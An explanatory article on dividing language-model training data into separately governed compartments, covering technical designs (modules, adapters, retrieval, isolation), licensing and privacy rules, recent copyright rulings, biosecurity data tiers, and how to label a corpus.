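# Data compartmentalization in machine learning: dividing training data into groups that can be governed separately

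## What it means to divide training data into compartments

Data compartmentalization is a way of building machine-learning models that lets developers control parts of the training data after training. The developer sorts the data into groups subject to different rules, such as licensed news articles, patient records, or virology papers, and designs the model so that each group's influence can be turned on for some users, turned off for others, or permanently removed.

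Ordinary training does not allow groups of data to be governed separately. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The function depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. A training program feeds the model a passage, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, on passages throughout the corpus.

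Suppose a model trains on a passage from a newspaper and then on one from a chemistry textbook. Both passages adjust the same weights, and the second adjustment starts from where the first ended. After a few hundred thousand steps, no weight reflects the newspaper alone. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that, because of this mixing, developers cannot cleanly remove one source's influence or trace an output back to the source responsible for it.

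The mixing matters once somebody has a claim on part of the data. If the newspaper's licence runs out in two years, the developer can delete the articles from its disks, but this doesn't change the weights that the articles helped to set. If the licence covers only paying subscribers, the developer has no version of the model trained without the articles to offer everyone else. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where each record has a location and an administrator can delete it. The reliable way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it, which is often prohibitively expensive. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defends leaving the trained model alone when one person asks for erasure, but acknowledges that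 no enforcement action has tested that position. So in practice developers make what *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) calls a one-time decision about which sources to include.

### What a compartment is

*Examining Data Compartmentalization for AI Governance* (Mitchell, Triantafillou and Kairouz, 2024), a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning and regulation, also starts from the fact that training fuses data into a model's weights. It examines whether dividing the data into "semantically meaningful groups" would give developers finer control, both when they train a model and when they serve it to users. The groups may differ in level of risk, permitted uses and expiry date. A compartment, then, is a group of training data governed by one set of rules on those three properties.

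Training data can be divided into compartments by risk, permitted use and expiry. Virology papers are risky because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Permitted use may be limited by a licence that bars commercial applications, or by what the data is suitable for. A collection of toxic posts, for example, helps a research tool recognise abuse but doesn't belong in a public chatbot. Data can also expire, as when a licence obliges the developer to remove an entire dataset after a fixed period. These three properties vary independently, so a dangerous virology paper can be usable for any purpose with no end date, while a harmless cookbook can be under a licence that soon lapses. Sorting by topic alone is therefore not enough, since two documents about the same virus belong in different compartments if different rules apply to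 them.

The paper aimed to bring several existing techniques under one description and to set out hypotheses and open questions about whether they suit policymakers' concerns. It also suggests that compartments may offer a path towards data attribution, the tracing of outputs to training data. Sébastien Krier was a fourth author on an earlier version, which Mitchell, Kairouz and colleagues wrote for the ICML conference the same year.

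In *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023) used the name "Compartmentalized Diffusion Models" for image generators trained on separate data sources and combined only when producing a picture. In *AI model disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) listed compartmentalization among five ways to remove unwanted data from a model. In their account, the developer splits the data into disjoint subsets, or shards, trains a submodel on each, and combines the submodels' outputs. To remove some data, the developer deletes or retrains the submodels trained on it.

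Shards need not group related data. One baseline method in the survey by Achille and colleagues splits the data at random, which works well enough if removal requests arrive one document at a time. But when a licence ends on ten thousand articles at once, those articles are spread across every shard, so every submodel needs retraining. Grouping data by the rules that govern it avoids this, because the developer only has to drop one shard. However, Achille and colleagues also warn that a submodel trained on a single domain overfits to it, and that a collection of such submodels may perform far worse than one model trained on everything. This matters when data is divided for governance, because a compartment is often a single publisher or subject. The usual solution is to give all the compartments a common base model, trained on a large and varied body of text that nobody expects to withdraw.

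Two papers use the word "compartmentalization" for different subjects. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* applies it to data-centre workloads, as a way to verify that no frontier training run is under way. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, apply it to a network's tendency to store the same knowledge twice when it appears in, for example, two languages.

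### The parts of a language model

Developers usually train a model in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses a broad corpus. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of text.

The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a passage, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Researchers can measure the loss on one compartment's text alone, so a rise in loss on virology papers after the virology compartment is switched off is evidence that the model has lost some ability.

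Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between the tokens of a passage, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. The feed-forward network multiplies that list by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the network's neurons. Earlier research found much of a transformer's knowledge and memorized text in these networks, which makes them a natural place to put a removable piece. Ghosal and colleagues cite this research as the reason for their own design.

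One kind of removable piece is an expert, a feed-forward network that stands beside others in the same layer. A further function, the router, scores the experts for each token and runs only those with the highest scores. If *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* for token *x*, the layer returns

*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *M*ᵢ(*x*),

where *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the share that the router gives to expert *i*, and is zero for every expert it did not select. Having experts does not by itself separate any data. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, developers train all the experts together on the whole corpus to save computation, and as Golatkar and colleagues point out, each expert then still contains information about all of it. Separation comes from controlling which data reach which expert during training.

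Adapters are small sets of weights added to an existing model. The most common type, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* and *A* are only 16 wide, the adapter for that matrix holds about 131,000, less than one percent as many. A developer can therefore store one adapter per compartment and load only those a user is allowed to use. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement for both access control and data removal. However, an adapter may be too small to learn as much from the data as a model would in pretraining.

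Retrieval uses data without changing the model's weights. The developer puts text into a searchable collection called a datastore. When a question arrives, a program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Some systems instead use the passages to adjust the next-token probabilities directly.

### Four places to put a compartment

The developer can leave out the newspaper archive, which is licensed for two years and for subscribers only. No weight then depends on the archive, and the developer has nothing to withdraw when the licence ends. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, treat a set of separately trained models, each with different data filtered out, as the gold standard for controlling access, because it is hard to get a model to reveal data it was never trained on. But five groups of users with different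 permissions need five training runs, and a user who gains permission later has to wait for another run. Leaving data out also makes a model less capable. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, found that performance fell significantly when they trained only on text with little legal risk.

One remedy is to keep the riskier text in a datastore that the model searches when it answers. For a newspaper's archive, this gives more detailed control than any other placement. The developer can hide the archive from non-subscribers, delete a single article on request, and show which passages the search returned for a given answer. However, the model doesn't learn what it would have learned by training on the archive, and each answer depends on the search finding the right passage.

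A module is an expert or adapter tied to one compartment, and it learns from the archive. The developer switches it on for subscribers, leaves it off for others, and deletes it after two years. Control is coarser because comparing answers with the module on and off shows whether the archive made a difference but not which article did, and removing one article means retraining the module. Shi and colleagues have data owners train their experts separately, while Roland and colleagues build the modules into a single pretraining run.

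The archive can instead go into the shared core, the part of the model that is active for every user. As in ordinary training, whatever the model learns from the archive can then combine with what it learns from everything else, and every user benefits, including people the licence excludes. To withdraw the archive later, the developer must retrain the model, perhaps from a checkpoint saved before training on the archive began, or try to unlearn the archive by adjusting the finished weights. Such unlearning is fragile, because fine-tuning on a few examples can bring the knowledge back. The core is the right place for data that nobody is likely to withdraw. Achille and colleagues call such data a "safe core".

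One system can use all four placements, with public-domain books in the core, the newspaper in a module, patient records in a datastore, and the most dangerous laboratory protocols left out.

### Exact and approximate isolation

Placing a compartment in a module does not settle how completely switching it off removes the data. Suppose there are only two compartments, *A*, a public-domain encyclopedia, and *B*, the newspaper archive. The developer trains the core on *A*, freezes it, and then trains a module on *B*. The core's weights are the result of training on *A* alone, which we can write as *T*(*A*). With the module off, the answer to a question *x* is

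*f*(*x*; *T*(*A*)),

and *B* appears nowhere in the expression. Replace the archive with another newspaper, or with random letters, and every answer with the module off stays the same. This is exact isolation. The evidence for it is the training procedure itself, so it does not rest on how the model happened to score in a test.

A design provides only approximate isolation if training on *B* updates the core as well as the module. The core's weights then become *T*(*A*, *B*), and switching the module off leaves *f*(*x*; *T*(*A*, *B*)). The module may have absorbed nearly everything specific to the archive, and tests may find almost no trace of it in the core, but the design no longer rules a trace out. Roland and colleagues accept this deliberately, letting restricted text update the core with an adjustable probability, because the model becomes more competent on that text when the core can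 learn from it too.

Developers usually judge approximate isolation against a reference model, trained from scratch without *B*. In an invented example, the full system has a loss of 2.4 on unseen articles from the newspaper, the reference model 3.0, and the system with the newspaper's module off 2.9. The gap of 0.1 suggests that the core has kept some information from *B*. A loss of 3.6 would not mean better removal, though. Achille and colleagues describe a classifier that has forgotten a photograph of a dog, which should still answer "dog" if a model that never saw the photograph would. Matching the reference model is the sensible target for an expired licence, but for dangerous knowledge a developer may prefer a higher loss, provided that the knowledge is really gone and a little fine-tuning does not restore it.

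Isolation is exact only if compartment *B* has no influence on any part of the system that stays on, including the router. If the developer trained the router on both compartments and keeps it unchanged after deleting the module, some influence of *B* survives in the routing. Exact isolation removes the influence of particular data, but the model may still produce similar content based on other data. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something resembling Spiderman, since models generalize from their other training data. They avoid the established term "exact unlearning" because readers may overestimate what it guarantees. In the newspaper's case, if the encyclopedia repeats one of the newspaper's scoops, the model may repeat the scoop with the module off, even though the isolation is exact.

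## Writing the rules for each compartment: risk, permitted use and expiry

Most rules for a compartment come from outside the company that trains the model. A publisher sets the terms of a licence, a legislature passes a data protection law, a client insists on confidentiality, and biosecurity experts warn that certain findings could help someone make a weapon. None of them write in terms of weights and modules, so the developer has to translate their demands into operations a system can carry out. Four operations cover most cases: never train on the data, restrict it to certain users, remove it by a date, and attribute answers to their source.

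### Permitted use

Creative Commons, a non-profit, writes standard licences that authors can attach to their work. One common condition bars uses aimed mainly at commercial gain. A company that sells access to an ordinary model has to leave such text out or negotiate with each author. If the text has its own compartment, the company could switch it on for academic users and off for paying customers. This may still breach the licence, because the company's training of a module on the text might itself count as commercial use, whoever the users are. Another common condition requires credit to the author, which a datastore, unlike a module, can give by showing the passage behind an answer.

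These conditions matter only if the developer needs permission to use the data. In the United States, that depends on fair use, which allows some copying without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, a trial judge held in 2025 that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The first US appeal court to consider AI training ruled against the developer in September 2026, on different facts. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool from question-and-answer pairs based on the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the court rejected ROSS's fair use defence and took into account the harm to a potential market for training-data licences. ROSS's tool did not generate text, and the court expressly distinguished cases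 about generative AI. But if other judges also take harm to the licensing market into account, more training data will come with contracts that set rules for its use.

In the EU, a 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has reserved that right. The rule for reserved works is therefore no training until the owner grants a licence.

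Contracts can permit fewer uses than copyright law does. PYMNTS's *AI Copyright Rulings Put Data Governance on the Institutional Agenda* gives the example of a university whose journal subscription lets staff read the articles but may not let the university feed years of them into an AI system. Some holders of patient data and pathogen sequences make users sign a data use agreement. According to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), these agreements set out acceptable uses and when the holder can revoke access. A software company that lets an AI developer train on its private code will normally want only its own engineers to benefit. Terms that name a group of people can be written directly into an access policy, which lists the compartments that a given user or use may draw on.

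Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. A hospital that wrote notes to treat patients can't assume it may train a public chatbot on them. Training a tool that helps the hospital's doctors treat patients is much closer to the original purpose, but the hospital still needs a legal basis for the training and must meet the GDPR's extra conditions for health data. The access policy also has to restrict what the tool is used for, not just who can use it, because a doctor with permission to use it could do research for an insurer.

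### Risk

The main risk with personal data is that the model repeats it to the wrong person. A sensible rule limits the compartment's use to people already allowed to read the records, and excludes details they do not need.

Dual-use science, which serves both medicine and weapons, is harder, because the harm can reach people who have no connection to the data. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that governments should use data to keep the most capable models from acquiring dangerous abilities. Limits on computing power restrict how much training a developer can do but not what the model learns. Evaluations come after training and can miss abilities. Data passes through many hands, from the laboratory that produces it to the vendor that sells it and the developer that trains on it, and a government can intervene at each point.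 Hausenloy and colleagues recommend five measures:

- hidden markers in dangerous datasets, which reveal when somebody has trained on them;
- compulsory filtering of harmful content;
- disclosure of training datasets to an outside evaluator;
- better security for datasets and for the programs that generate data;
- identity checks on developers who buy data.

Data is difficult to control because copying it costs almost nothing, one person's use leaves it intact for everyone else, and people can move a dataset on a hard drive without a regulator seeing it. Synthetic data, which a model generates for other models to learn from, could bypass controls on collected data. A compartmentalized system has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the developer uses the virology module to write practice questions and then trains the shared core on them, restricted knowledge reaches every user. The compartment's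 rules therefore have to cover text that the module generates.

Filtering can also remove useful data. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model may need to see racist text to recognize it. A compartment avoids this problem, but it doesn't stop anyone who has a copy of the dataset from training a different model on it.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) want controls on pathogen data before developers obtain it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank the data by what a model could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

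| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access | Audit logs, detection of unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores, a log of each user's intent |
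| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity | As for BDL-1, plus hardware keys, watermarks and monitoring across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug or vaccine resistance in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the use | As for BDL-2, plus a trusted research environment, decoy data and real-time risk scores |
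| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance | As for BDL-3, plus recorded provenance, facial recognition and federated learning across institutions |

A trusted research environment is a secure facility where approved researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that pass a check. If they train a model there on highly hazardous data, the facility should bar them from exporting the raw weights.

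Part of the evidence that this kind of data matters comes from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model then did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses. When some of the Bloomfield team fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses, its perplexity on unseen ones fell, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. So leaving data out of training does limit a model, but anyone with the weights and the missing data can undo some of the effect. The higher levels also rest on the assumption that measurements of how viruses behave teach a model more about dangerous traits than genetic sequences alone. The paper acknowledges that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if predicting from sequences works well enough in general.

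A language-model developer could use these levels but would have to adapt them. The proposal covers newly created data, not papers already in print, and it leaves the exact definitions to a Pathogen Data Board that the US Congress would have to create. It would also lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly does the most good. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), considers how the system would have worked early in that pandemic. A developer could prepare for such an outbreak by giving the virology compartment a review date and naming someone who can relax its rules quickly.

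Rules on risk can combine filtering, refusal and restricted access. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends that developers remove one class of content from pretraining and refuse requests for it, with an exception for researchers who test the filtering. A second class would stay available to verified scientists under institutional oversight. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access too, with criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. But *BioTIER* reports that nobody has systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity, so a developer that restricts access to vetted users may have to build the vetting process itself.

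### Expiry

If a publisher licenses its archive until the end of 2028, the developer knows in advance when it must remove all the articles. Personal data is less predictable. The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets an organization keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, so a hospital's records may expire at different times. Where the hospital relies on consent, a patient can withdraw it at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful, but under Article 17 the patient can then demand erasure unless the hospital has another legal ground for keeping the data. A module suits the publisher's archive because the developer can remove it all at once on the known date. A datastore suits hospital notes because it makes many small removals on unknown dates much easier.

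Deleting the files is simple in either case, but the developer's obligations for a model already trained on them are harder to determine, because courts and regulators disagree about whether the model still contains the data.

### Does a trained model still contain the data?

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular songs. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that users could get long, nearly verbatim passages with requests as simple as asking for the lyrics of a named song. In November 2025 the Munich court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation from Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were. According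 to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it also did not matter that the models hold them as probability values and not as plain text. The judges inferred from the output that the models contained the lyrics, because the passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence.

OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not the memorization of lyrics in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* adds that the judges recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but left it to the provider to prevent further infringements.

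A London judge reached a different result the same month. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training because the evidence pointed to servers outside the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in dispute, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The court still had to decide whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" when people downloaded it in the UK. In her judgment, published by the National Archives, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith compared the model with a memory chip from an earlier case. The chip had been an infringing copy only while it held a copy of the protected work. She found that exposure to Getty's photographs had altered Stable Diffusion's weights, but that the weights had never stored a photograph.

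The Munich and London rulings may be closer than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests when it describes them as directly contradictory. The London judge reasoned that an article that has never held a copy can't be an infringing copy, so a claimant who proved that a model did store a particular photograph might get a different result. The Munich judges had long passages of lyrics in front of them, while the London judge no longer had a claim about outputs to decide. The two courts do differ in how they describe weights. The Munich court took the ability to reproduce a work as enough to show that the model contained it, while the London judge saw the weights as purely the product of learned patterns.

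Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed. It argues that the Munich court misunderstood how models work, because they learn statistical relationships and do not store retrievable copies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). In a follow-up High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers might differ on the point. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

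The Munich court extended its reasoning to music in July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against Suno, the maker of an AI music generator. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, title and style of six songs but no melody or harmony, and the model produced recognizable versions of the music. In its statement, reproduced in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, the court again treated memorization in the model as copying. The judges also applied US law to the copies Suno made during training in the United States, and rejected fair use because the songs reappeared in the outputs. This judgment is not final either. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second judgment is weak evidence of how a higher court will rule.

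The EU's Court of Justice is due to rule in the coming months on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, but the ruling may not settle whether the mining exception covers training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court a non-binding opinion in November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that Szpunar considered training permissible in principle under the exception, but called the question hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini model on the publisher's articles. His main concern was retrieval. A chatbot may infringe the publisher's rights if it fetches an article and its answer recognizably reproduces the article's form of expression, and he did not think the exception covered the retrieval process in the case. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that bare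 facts remain free to use. If the court agrees with Szpunar on retrieval, moving a news archive from the model's weights to a datastore will not remove the need for a licence. He also gave weight to a provider's safeguards, including respect for access restrictions, which is a legal reason to enforce an access policy carefully.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024), the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, tells them to judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting training subjects' data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. If a model passes, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself. If a developer broke the law in training, the authorities can go as far as ordering the deletion of the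 dataset or even the model, as *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* notes. A hospital would most want guidance on compatible purposes and on special categories of data such as health records, but the opinion covers neither, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

The Munich judges and the EDPB both look at what people can get out of a model, so under their approach a single model may contain a famous song that appeared thousands of times in its training data but nothing recognizable from an obscure news report. A developer would have to test each compartment's text before claiming that it may keep the weights after the licence expires. A contract can avoid this uncertainty by requiring the developer to delete any module trained on the publisher's archive, whether or not its weights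 count as copies. If the licence only requires the deletion of "all copies" by the end of 2028, the publisher can cite the Munich ruling to argue that this includes the weights, and the developer can cite the London ruling to argue that it doesn't.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken a different approach, based on how a company made its model. Everalbum, a photo app company, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the models it had developed with those pictures, as well as photographs from closed accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar requirement in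 2023 over its use of facial recognition in shops. The WW and Rite Aid orders covered even models developed only partly with the data. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the remedy went too far.

An order of this kind could force a developer to delete its entire model if it had used the data in ordinary training. Exact isolation offers a defence, because the developer used the disputed data to train the module but not the core. Approximate isolation offers a much weaker defence, because if the rule concerns how the model was made, it doesn't help to show that tests find hardly any trace of the data in the core. It is untested whether the FTC would accept the deletion of a module instead of a whole model.

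In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that Anthropic's central library of pirated books was not fair use. In 2025 the company agreed to a settlement that required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from them. The settlement did not require it to destroy any trained model. A developer cannot know in advance whether a remedy will cover only files or trained models too, so it needs a record of which files went into which compartment and which weights were trained on those files.

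### From rules to operations

The table applies the four operations to an invented corpus with five compartments. The news licence covers only the publisher's paying subscribers. The two clients' code shares a row because their contracts have the same terms, but the developer must keep the two clients' code separate. None of the four restricted compartments may go into the shared core.

| Compartment | Never train | Restrict by user | Remove by a date | Attribute |
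|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open text | Works whose owners have reserved their rights | No restriction | No fixed date; act on valid erasure requests | Credit authors where the licence requires it |
| News archive licensed until the end of 2028 | Agency and freelance articles that the publisher has no right to license | The publisher's paying subscribers | 31 December 2028, for the files, the datastore and any module | Name the publisher and link to the article |
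| Hospital notes | Names, addresses and other details that staff do not need | That hospital's staff, for patient care only | When each record's retention period ends, or earlier after a valid erasure request | Show staff which record supports an answer |
| Virology papers | Methods for making a virus more dangerous | Vetted users with institutional oversight | No fixed date; review the risk every year and at once in an outbreak | Cite the paper |
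| Two clients' private code | Passwords and access keys | Each client's own engineers, for that client's code only | The day each client's contract ends | Show the client's engineers the source file and any open-source licence notice |

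## Drawing the boundaries and labelling the corpus

A publisher's archive is easy to put in a compartment because it comes from one owner under one contract. But most of a training corpus comes from web crawls and other people's collections, which mix text under different rules, sometimes in the same file. The developer has to decide which differences between documents justify a boundary, then label millions of documents accurately enough to keep the groups separate.

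### What to divide by

Dividing by owner makes sense when an owner may leave. In the design of Shi and colleagues, each data owner trains a separate expert, so the owner is the natural boundary. GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a publicly funded language model, has all its private contributors sign the same agreement, so one access rule could cover them all. But if one news publisher left, the developer could remove its text cleanly only if that text had its own compartment. Dividing by licence is simpler when many owners offer the same terms and few are likely to withdraw, as with open-source code. Dividing by date is useful when text expires on a schedule. If a broadcaster licenses each year's transcripts for five years, the developer can keep one compartment per year and delete the oldest every January.

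Topic and sensitivity concern what a model could learn or reveal. Developers of biological models have mostly divided their data by organism. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Sensitivity is harder to detect than topic, because a textbook chapter on how influenza spreads and a protocol for making it spread faster use much the same vocabulary.

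All these divisions group data by something that a rule refers to. Random sharding does not, so even a small withdrawal affects nearly every shard. Suppose a publisher withdraws 100 articles from a corpus split at random into 20 shards. The chance that a particular shard received none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so roughly nine times in ten all 20 submodels need retraining. The developer also can't hide the articles from non-subscribers by switching off one shard, because the articles are spread across nearly all of them. Random shards do have the advantage of resembling one another. Every submodel is trained on every subject, so losing one does little harm, whereas dropping a compartment built around a subject or a publisher may remove most of the system's knowledge of the subject it covered.

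### When licence and subject disagree

Min and colleagues built the Open License Corpus for their SILO models and sorted it by how permissive each licence is. Public-domain text carries no copyright restrictions. The MIT, Apache and BSD software licences mainly require users to include a copy of the licence. Attribution licences require credit to the author, and the team left this category out of its main experiments because it is unclear what crediting an author would mean for a language model. The team treated everything else, including web pages with no clear licence, as restricted and excluded it from the corpus. The table gives the size of each category in billions of tokens.

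| Subject | Public domain | Permissive software licence | Attribution licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 27.1 | – | 0.07 |
| Code | – | 58.9 | – |
| Conversation | – | 5.9 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | – | 3.5 | – |
| Science | 1.2 | – | 70.3 |
| Books | 2.9 | – | – |
| News | 0.2 | – | 0.01 |
| Encyclopedias | – | – | 37.0 |
| Total so far, adding categories from left to right | 31.4 | 99.6 | 228.3 |

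These columns make legal sense, but they are poor units for a model because they also tend to separate subjects. The public-domain column is 86 percent law, and 98 percent of the science is under attribution licences. If a developer made each column a compartment and switched off the attribution one, the model would lose nearly all its science, although no rule about science required that. Min and colleagues' own models did worse on subjects that their training data lacked. The model trained only on public-domain text had a perplexity of 13.5 on code from GitHub, compared with 2.7 for the one also trained on software-licensed text. Adding the attribution category cut perplexity on Wikipedia from 20.3 to 11.3. The models with more data also trained for longer, so the new subjects may not account for the whole gain.

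One remedy is to label each document by licence and topic and give each large combination its own module. The licence then determines who may use a module, and the topic keeps its contents coherent. The developer should also check that the shared core has some text on every important subject.

Licence categories also depend on time and place. Min and colleagues note that the Project Gutenberg books in their corpus are in the public domain in the United States, but that some may still be under copyright elsewhere. A developer with users in several countries might need a separate compartment for those books, and would have to move titles into the open compartment as their copyrights expire. Even permissively licensed text may contain personal data, and other laws may restrict its use.

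Two careful teams can also read the same licence differently. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text but requires them to share adaptations on the same terms. Min and colleagues put Wikipedia's text in the attribution category. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) excluded it, because a trained model might count as an adaptation and the project wanted commercial users to be free to choose their own terms. As a partial replacement, the project generated Dutch sentences from Wikidata, a database of facts with no copyright restrictions. A developer should therefore record the licence and not just a label such as "open", so that it can redraw the boundary if a court settles the question.

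### Documents that fall under two rules

A virology paper in a subscription journal could go in the virology compartment, which is for vetted researchers, or the journal's compartment, which is for its subscribers. If the developer puts it in the virology compartment, vetted researchers without a subscription can draw on it, which breaches the licence. If it goes in the journal's compartment, subscribers who haven't been vetted can draw on it. Putting a copy in each is worse, because both groups then have access.

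The paper needs a compartment whose users satisfy both rules and which expires when the earlier permission ends. If the first rule allows the users in set *U*₁ until date *t*₁, and the second allows those in *U*₂ until *t*₂, the right policy is

users = *U*₁ ∩ *U*₂, expiry = min(*t*₁, *t*₂).

Applying this everywhere produces many compartments. Ten rules that may each apply or not apply to a document give up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Most will be empty, and many of the rest will hold too little text to train a useful module. The developer can merge a small group into a stricter compartment if everyone with access to that compartment may also use the group, and if the compartment expires no later than the group does. Otherwise, the developer can put the group in a datastore, which handles small groups well, or leave the text out. Ghosal and colleagues work with about six million sources,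 but that requires a different kind of module.

Labels should be finer than the compartments. A developer can easily merge two labelled groups before training, but dividing a group means labelling it again, and dividing a trained module means retraining it. Novak, Deutscher and colleagues make a similar argument about metadata in general in the 2025 Google white paper *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*, saying that collecting detailed records after training is slow and expensive.

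### Risk levels and a commercial boundary

The GPT-NL team assesses each collection separately, according to van Oort and colleagues. It first runs a sample through language and quality filters and reads examples near the cut-offs. It then adjusts the filters, applies them to the whole collection, and removes duplicates, personal data and harmful language. Next, it assigns a risk level based on how much harmful language, remaining personal information or poor quality could damage a model. The team can reject a collection at this stage. If it accepts a risky collection, it will generally repeat it less often in training than a safer one.

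The risk level therefore changes the training mix, but nobody can use it to control access after training. The team kept historical archives that contain a lot of harmful content because they also hold much of the Netherlands' cultural history. These archives influence the same weights as all the other data. With compartments, a developer could use the same assessment to make the archives available to historians and switch them off in a public chatbot.

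A risk level for a whole collection can also hide large differences within it. In GPT-NL's published metadata, the entry for the Dutch Language Institute covers six corpora, from thirteenth-century documents to transcribed telephone calls. According to the notes, the calls may contain personal information, but the question is irrelevant for the medieval texts. If the whole entry became one compartment, the rules for the calls would apply to the medieval texts too.

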